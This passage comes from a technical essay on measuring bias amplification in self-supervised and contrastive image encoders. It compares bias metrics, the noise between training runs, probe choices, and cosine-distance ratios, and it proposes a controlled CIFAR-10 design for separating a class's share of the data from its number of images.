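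Their version covers every combination of attributes that occurs in the data and averages the absolute changes. This stops increases and decreases from cancelling, as they did in another of their models, where changes of 0.61 and −0.60 summed to nearly zero. But a model that reduced the share of men among surgeons from 85% to 78% would score the same as one that raised it to 92%. Absolute values also turn noise into apparent amplification. For a combination with 20 test images split evenly between men and women, chance alone would typically shift the share by about 9 percentage points.

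No metric is reliable if its labels leave out the relevant feature. In *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025) selected captions in which men and women appeared equally often with each object but with different verbs, such as men lying on beds and women sitting on them. Metrics based on gender and object labels showed no bias. A score based on guessing gender from the rest of the caption rose from 0.64 to 0.89 as the difference in verbs grew.

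The choice of metric can even determine whether bias appears to have grown or shrunk. Nair and colleagues measured racial bias in the captioning model BLIP after covering the people in the photographs with boxes. The scores, multiplied by 100, were −46.6 for DPA, −5.3 for an older caption metric, 0.7 for the directional metric and 31.2 for their own metric. Part of the difference is legitimate, because the metrics define bias differently, but a single score still can't establish amplification.

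### Random variation and the choice of probe

Amplification scores vary more between training runs than accuracy does. Wang and Russakovsky trained three kinds of network five times each on CelebA. They could rank the networks consistently by average precision, a measure of accuracy, but not by amplification, because the 95% intervals overlapped too much. The ratio of majority to minority images clearly affected amplification, so repeated runs can detect the influence of imbalance. Of the 48 fairness papers they surveyed, 25 gave no error bars.

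The cut-off for making a prediction can matter even more. The COCO model predicted men in 75.6% of the photographs, but men appear in only 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the cut-off so that the two shares matched, nearly all of the original amplification disappeared, and the 2017 score fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' correction reduced the score only to 0.021.

All these metrics are computed from outputs, so applying them to a representation requires a probe. The probe's labels, its cut-off and when pretraining stops can all change the result. Nicollier and colleagues found that the equalised-odds gap grew almost tenfold within one pretraining run, and they warn that choosing the checkpoint by accuracy alone would favour a much less fair encoder. A comparison of two pretraining methods should therefore fix the stopping rule in advance or report the gap throughout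 training.

### Measuring the vectors directly

Average cosine distance avoids the probe, and Maity and colleagues based their representation harm ratio on it. But an average distance can fall without any merging. Suppose that a share c of every vector's squared length lies along one direction that all images have in common. The cosine distance between any two images is then

$$(1-c)\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

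where θ is the angle between the remaining parts of the vectors. If c is 0 after balanced pretraining and 0.3 after imbalanced pretraining, every ratio is 0.70. That looks worse than the 0.78 for automobiles and trucks, yet a linear classifier could ignore the common direction and separate the classes as well as before.

This objection does not undermine the CIFAR-10 result, because the ratios between vehicles and animals stayed close to 1. It also does not affect the gender version of the ratio, because both distances come from the same model and the factor 1 − c cancels. In other experiments, researchers could subtract the average vector before calculating the cosines, or report the ratios for unrelated classes as a control.

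Average distance also mixes the separation between two classes with the spread inside each one. If D(l, m) is the average cosine distance between classes l and m, and every vector has length 1, then the squared distance between the centres of the classes is

$$2D(l,m) - D(l,l) - D(m,m)$$

The squared distance between two classes' centres can change much more than D(l, m), the average distance between the classes. For example, if the average distance after balanced pretraining is 0.50 between automobiles and trucks and 0.30 within each class, the squared distance between the centres is 0.40. The measured ratios for rare automobiles are 0.78 between the classes and 1.04 among automobiles. If the trucks' spread stays the same, these ratios reduce the squared distance between the centres by 58%, to about 0.17, while the average distance between the classes falls by only 22%. The starting distances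 are invented, so the true figure could be quite different. But the harm ratio may well understate how far the centres moved, and checking would require no new training.

The distance between class centres doesn't determine how many mistakes a classifier makes, because it weights every dimension alike, regardless of how much the images vary along each one. For example, one pair of classes might have centres at (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), with images varying along the second dimension with a standard deviation of 0.02. The cosine distance between the centres is only 0.02, but a classifier using the second dimension would almost never make a mistake. Another pair might have centres at (1, 1) and (1, −1) and a standard deviation of 1 along that dimension. The distance is 50 times larger, but the classifier would get 16% of the images wrong.

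Dividing the separation between two classes by their spread along the direction that best separates them would give a better guide to errors. It might help explain why SimSiam's classifiers confused automobiles with trucks more than SimCLR's did, even though SimSiam merged the two classes slightly less.

A nearest-neighbour classifier labels an image according to the labelled images closest to it, so it relies on distances but still produces countable errors. Almpanakis and Kreshuk report recall (the share of a class that a classifier recognises) for rare classes with both a linear probe and a classifier that uses five neighbours. If imbalance lowered the nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy but not the linear probe's, the information would still be in the representation, but similarity searches would work less well.

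### Whether the scores predict behaviour

A measure of bias in a pretrained model is most useful if it predicts what happens when people use the model. Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested this on ten CLIP models chosen to have similar accuracy but different levels of bias. They attached each one to the same frozen language model through a small trained network, then measured bias in the combined systems' answers to questions about images and in their captions.

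They calculated 28 correlations between bias before and after this step, across different metrics, tasks and groups. None was statistically significant, and the strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06). For example, a model that was better at matching captions to photographs of lighter-skinned people wasn't reliably better at answering questions about them.

With ten models, though, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed moderate relationships. It is better evidence that the scores are unreliable guides than that bias never carries over.

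Ramos and colleagues think the language model may explain the result. The average similarity of the connected models' image representations rose from 0.940 before training to 0.994 after. They conclude that adaptation makes the original bias largely irrelevant. That may hold for this way of using CLIP, but it doesn't necessarily hold for uses that leave the representation unchanged. They cite earlier research in which CLIP's biases did affect such tasks.

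The bias score also depended on the choice of photographs. Among 29 CLIP models, the one with the fourth-lowest gender bias on the whole dataset had the highest on photographs with guitars. Gender bias on the whole dataset had a correlation of 0.59 with gender bias on watermarked images, but −0.01 with gender bias on sports images. A ranking of models on one set of images may therefore not hold on another, even before anyone adapts the models.

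*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) found a similar gap between associations and decisions in language models. The study used Chilean surnames, some of which suggest high social status. Eight models first divided 100 points among possible types of school and university for a person with each surname. They then scored applicants for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid. Only the applicants' names differed.

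Seven of the eight models clearly associated elite surnames with high status. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62 more points than common ones, but its scores for applicants with the two kinds of surname differed by only 0.01 points. In five models, the effect on decisions was within 0.1 standard deviations of zero, the range set in advance as practically zero. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision effect was 0.20 (p = 0.63).

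That correlation is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from about −0.59 to 0.79 for eight models. Nearly all the decision effects are also close to zero, so any score would be hard to use to predict the differences between models. The finding that a large association can exist without a noticeable effect on decisions is better supported. However, the applicants' files gave the models plenty of relevant evidence, and a surname might matter more when there is less. Abdullah X had planned to repeat some tests and try English prompts but ran over budget.

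Neither study tests the distance measures directly. Ramos and colleagues scored CLIP by how it matched images with text, and Abdullah X measured associations from the models' answers. But nobody has shown that distance ratios predict behaviour better, and the biographies include a counterexample, in which female attorneys' closeness to female paralegals didn't lead to matching errors.

### How the reference can reverse the verdict

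Per-group accuracy is the most direct measure, but even then the answer can depend on how the drop in accuracy is expressed. Suppose that imbalance reduces a minority group's accuracy from 90% to 75% under supervised training, and from 60% to 47% under contrastive training. The drop is larger under supervised training in percentage points (15 versus 13), but larger under contrastive training as a share of the accuracy without imbalance (22% versus 17%).

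| Measure of the loss | Supervised | Contrastive | Which lost more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 15 | 13 | Supervised |
| Share of original accuracy | 17% | 22% | Contrastive |
| Share of accuracy above chance (ten classes) | 19% | 26% | Contrastive |
| Increase in the number of errors | 150% | 33% | Supervised |

Contrastive training shows relative amplification by two of these measures and the opposite by the other two. All four are valid. Someone who wants to know how many more people the system will misclassify should use percentage points, while someone who wants to know how much of its ability a method keeps when the data is imbalanced might prefer the share. Someone choosing a model would probably pick the supervised one in any case, because it is still right 75% of the time.

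Measuring the loss in points rather than as a share of starting accuracy can change which method appears to amplify more, because the two methods start from such different accuracies. In this example, the two measures conflict whenever the contrastive model loses between 10 and 15 points. Researchers should report both, and if they conflict, the evidence doesn't support a simple statement about which method amplifies more.

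For average accuracy, the direction of Liu and colleagues' main result doesn't depend on the choice of scale. They emphasise the share of accuracy lost, but the supervised models also lost more percentage points in all ten ImageNet comparisons with MoCo v2, and their errors grew by a larger percentage. Nobody has checked whether the same is true for rare classes.

A change in the reference data can have the same effect. Wang and Russakovsky measured how strongly occupations influenced the choice of pronoun in a model that fills in missing words. For the same model outputs, amplification was 0.137 compared with an equal use of "he" and "she", 0.037 compared with Wikipedia, and −0.125 compared with US employment statistics. The negative value means that the model reduced the gender differences found in the labour market.

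### A design for measuring relative amplification

A direct test would compare encoders with the same architecture, trained on images drawn from the same pool, and vary only the objective and the balance of the data. It needs at least three objectives: ordinary supervised training, supervised contrastive training and a self-supervised method such as SimCLR. Comparing the first two shows the effect of the contrastive loss, and comparing the last two shows the effect of removing the labels. Adding SimSiam, which has no negative pairs, would help show whether they matter.

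All the methods should use the same image alterations. Supervised training often uses milder ones, and tight crops may cause both merging and stereotyped associations. Without this control, a difference between SimCLR and a supervised model could come from the cropping.

The data need more care, because making a class rare usually reduces both its share of the dataset and its number of images. Four versions of CIFAR-10 would largely separate these two changes.

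| Automobiles | Images in each other class | Automobiles' share | Total images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,550 | 4,550 | 10% | 45,500 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 1.1% | 45,500 |
| 500 | 500 | 10% | 5,000 |
| 50 | 500 | 1.1% | 4,550 |

Comparing the first two versions gives the total effect of imbalance in a dataset of fixed size. The second and third have the same number of automobiles but different shares, and the second and fourth have the same share but different numbers. These last two comparisons can't also hold the size of the dataset constant, because a class's share is its number of images divided by the total. But every objective would train on the same four versions, so no method would have the advantage of more images. Each encoder should also train for the same number of steps. If they made the same number of passes through the data instead, encoders trained on the second version would get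 about nine times as many updates as those trained on the third.

Researchers would then freeze each encoder and train the same probe on the same balanced labels. They would mainly measure the probe's accuracy on automobiles, along with the share of automobiles it mistakes for trucks. They should repeat the experiment with other rare classes, since imbalanced pretraining hurt some classes much more than others in Maity and colleagues' results. Training a second probe on imbalanced labels would show how well the encoders work for users who can't balance their labels.

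If A is accuracy on the rare class, the relative amplification in percentage points is a difference of differences:

$$\big(A^{\text{self}}_{\text{balanced}} - A^{\text{self}}_{\text{imbalanced}}\big) - \big(A^{\text{sup}}_{\text{balanced}} - A^{\text{sup}}_{\text{imbalanced}}\big)$$

A positive value means that imbalance reduces the self-supervised method's accuracy more. In the invented example, the value is 13 − 15, or −2. Researchers can also calculate it with shares of accuracy to see whether the sign changes.

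This quantity is noisy because it combines four accuracies, each of which varies randomly. If accuracy on the rare class varies between pretraining runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error with n runs of each kind is 2/√n. Detecting a true difference of 2 points 80% of the time would take about eight runs of each kind, and detecting 1 point would take about 32. The confidence interval should also account for the limited number of test images. This many runs is realistic for small networks on CIFAR-10, but ImageNet would require much more compute.

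The same design would work for people. Researchers could use biographies, keep the total number of surgeons fixed, vary the share who are women and test how well a probe recognises female surgeons. They would need to start from random weights, or at least measure the pretrained language model before contrastive training.

### What earlier studies lacked

Several studies have parts of this design, but none of those in the table below has all of it.

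| Study | Included a supervised model | Changed the imbalance | Separated share from number | Accuracy for each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mostly averages |
| Maity and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Almpanakis and Kreshuk | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fang and colleagues | Supervised only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sirotkin and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
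| Yfantidou and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Lotfinia and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Liu and colleagues came closest for object classes. They varied the number of images by shrinking whole datasets while keeping each class's share fixed, but they didn't vary a rare class's share while keeping its number of images fixed. They also repeated only the evaluation, so their error bars leave out the variation between pretraining runs. Maity and colleagues did repeat pretraining, but they didn't replace the images they removed, so their imbalanced datasets were about 10% smaller than the balanced one.

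Almpanakis and Kreshuk kept between a half and one twenty-fifth of the images in certain classes, which gives a useful range of imbalance. They also report recall for the worst class and the gap between rare and common classes, which can show failures that a good average would hide. However, they compare self-supervised methods with each other, and here too, removing images changes both a class's share of the data and its number of images.

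Among studies of people, Lotfinia and colleagues have the most complete design, although their balanced dataset is much smaller than the natural one. Comparing the effect of balancing between their supervised and contrastive encoders would give a difference of differences without new training.
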